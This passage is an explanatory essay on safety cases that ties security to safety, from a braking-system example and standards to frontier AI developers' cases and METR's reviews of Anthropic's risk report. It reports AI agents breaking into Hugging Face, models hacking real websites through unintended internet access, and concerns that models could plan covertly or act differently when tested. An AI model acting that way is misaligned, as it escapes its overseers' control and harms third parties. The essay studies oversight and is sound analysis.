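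Some claims can be worded the same way but are harder to support once attackers are considered. One is that the device a customer receives is equivalent to the one that was evaluated. According to the paper, this is tricky even without attackers, because a small change to a digital system can matter a great deal. Another is that the engineers have found the device's vulnerabilities. This is harder to show because a compromised software tool might insert malicious code or be designed to leave problems out of its results.

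Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant part of such a case has to deal with security explicitly. NPSA, the British government's protective security agency, agrees. Its guidance, *Security-informed safety*, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it doesn't consider security. Both also use the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe". The slogan holds where a safety claim depends on a security assumption, as with the signing key, but it is too strong if taken literally, since a leak of camera footage doesn't affect the brakes.

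There are good reasons to keep some of the work separate. Safety evidence often gets stronger over time, because every mile without an accident adds a little to it, while one newly discovered attack can suddenly make security evidence worthless. A combined risk figure can also mix a careful measurement with a guess. The earlier total of 51 failures per million demands, for example, looks like a measurement, but 50 of them came from an assumption about attacks. Secrecy is another reason, since a company may want many outsiders to check its crash tests but only a few people to know how it protects its keys.

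The best argument against completely separating safety and security is that backups can share a weakness that neither group of engineers would find alone. Safety engineers may count the main brake and the emergency brake as two barriers because they use different sensors and rarely fail together. Security engineers may know that both brakes receive updates from the same server. Only someone who knows both facts will see that a single intruder could disable both brakes. Bloomfield and colleagues say more generally that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers.

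The safety and security teams could sensibly use their own methods and keep their own records, but share their lists of hazards and assumptions. Each security assumption in the safety case would have a named person responsible for it and a list of events, such as a leaked key, that would reopen the case. Both teams could still overlook an assumption, so they have to look for assumptions together.

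### What standards and the law require

PAS 11281, a 2018 British code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles, is the most direct of several documents that already connect safety and security. It covers security policy and culture, the development process, defences in use, incidents, design, and the effect on the wider world. Bloomfield and colleagues compared the code with work on an experimental autonomous vehicle. They judged that a mature version of the vehicle might meet the code, but that industry would find the security requirements challenging. Developers often get a new vehicle working first and add security later. The researchers therefore recommend applying parts of the code from the start and checking early whether the rest is feasible.

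ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety in any industry. It discusses neural networks and other AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It connects security to safety by treating resistance to hostile inputs as one of the properties that affect risk. Other standards cover general computer security. TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a product such as a brake against it.

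For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (also 2024) is more specific. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by a network's inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, and it calls for an assurance argument. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity. A sticker that hides a stop sign concerns both safety and cybersecurity, because the network's output is inadequate and someone caused it on purpose. The manufacturer has to coordinate the two analyses.

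Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both safety and security. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. One paragraph covers errors and faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as possible remedies. Another covers attacks, including poisoned training data, hostile inputs and breaches of confidentiality. Article 15 doesn't require providers to trace how an attack could lead to an injury, although Article 9 requires them to manage risks to health and safety.

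An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to the braking system, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

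### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A brake has one job, so its developer can write a precise top claim. A general-purpose language model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a warehouse robot, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that its developer can't analyse the hazards of all these settings. The companies that build products on the model have to do that. The model's developer can still argue about dangers that arise before anyone builds a product, such as the model escaping from the computers used to train it.

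OpenAI began arguing for safety and security together after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, states that developers should have to document safety before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. The company calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

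According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had by November introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also cut off live internet access during the training of its most advanced models, and its strongest models continually tested the containment. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

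This is a clear advance on 2024, when Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or defence in depth in the company and government frameworks they examined. As with the brake, the safety claim depends on a security measure, in this case the isolation. The 35 seconds are good evidence that staff can stop a job quickly, but not that anyone will give the order. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. A convincing case would also need evidence about those decisions, such as the results of unannounced drills.

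### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives a fuller example of a developer's safety argument. One part argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's internal processing serves ends that a reasonable and fully informed person would object to. The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to plan something harmful without any sign of it in their written reasoning. Others are that the known misalignment does little harm, that serious unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

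In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines these claims one by one. He notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. The claim that they lack such capabilities therefore has a role like the signing key's. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but he worries that the evidence comes from tests, because a model with such capabilities might recognise a test and behave differently.

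He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

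One can consistently accept a conclusion while rejecting the reasons given for it. A cart that can't exceed walking pace may be fairly safe even if its pedestrian detector is poor. A maker who calls it safe because of its supposedly excellent detector has reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. This mistake may hurt nobody until the maker fits a faster motor and relies on the same detector. Similarly, the argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited gets weaker with every more capable model, and safeguards and alignment training then have to make up the difference. Anthropic's conclusion covered models up to 15 July, so the argument was already three months old when METR's review appeared on 20 October.

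Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious weakness, because a reassuring result is only weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. To take invented figures, suppose someone is 90 percent confident that a model's risk is low, and an assessment then rates the risk as low. If the assessment gives that rating to 95 percent of low-risk models and 80 percent of high-risk ones, the odds rise from 9:1 to 9 × 0.95/0.80, or about 10.7:1, and confidence rises only from 90 to 91 percent. If it gave that rating to just 5 percent of high-risk models, confidence would rise to more than 99 percent.

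Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR has reached similar verdicts on a different risk, that AI could speed up dangerous advances by automating research and development. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic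 had set for them.

The threshold had changed since the previous report. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He accepts that a company may relax a rule when it has good evidence, but thinks the standard for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. In the case for the brake, the equivalent would be raising the limit from two pedestrians in 1,000 to five after a bad series of tests, which would let the car satisfy its top claim without making it any safer.
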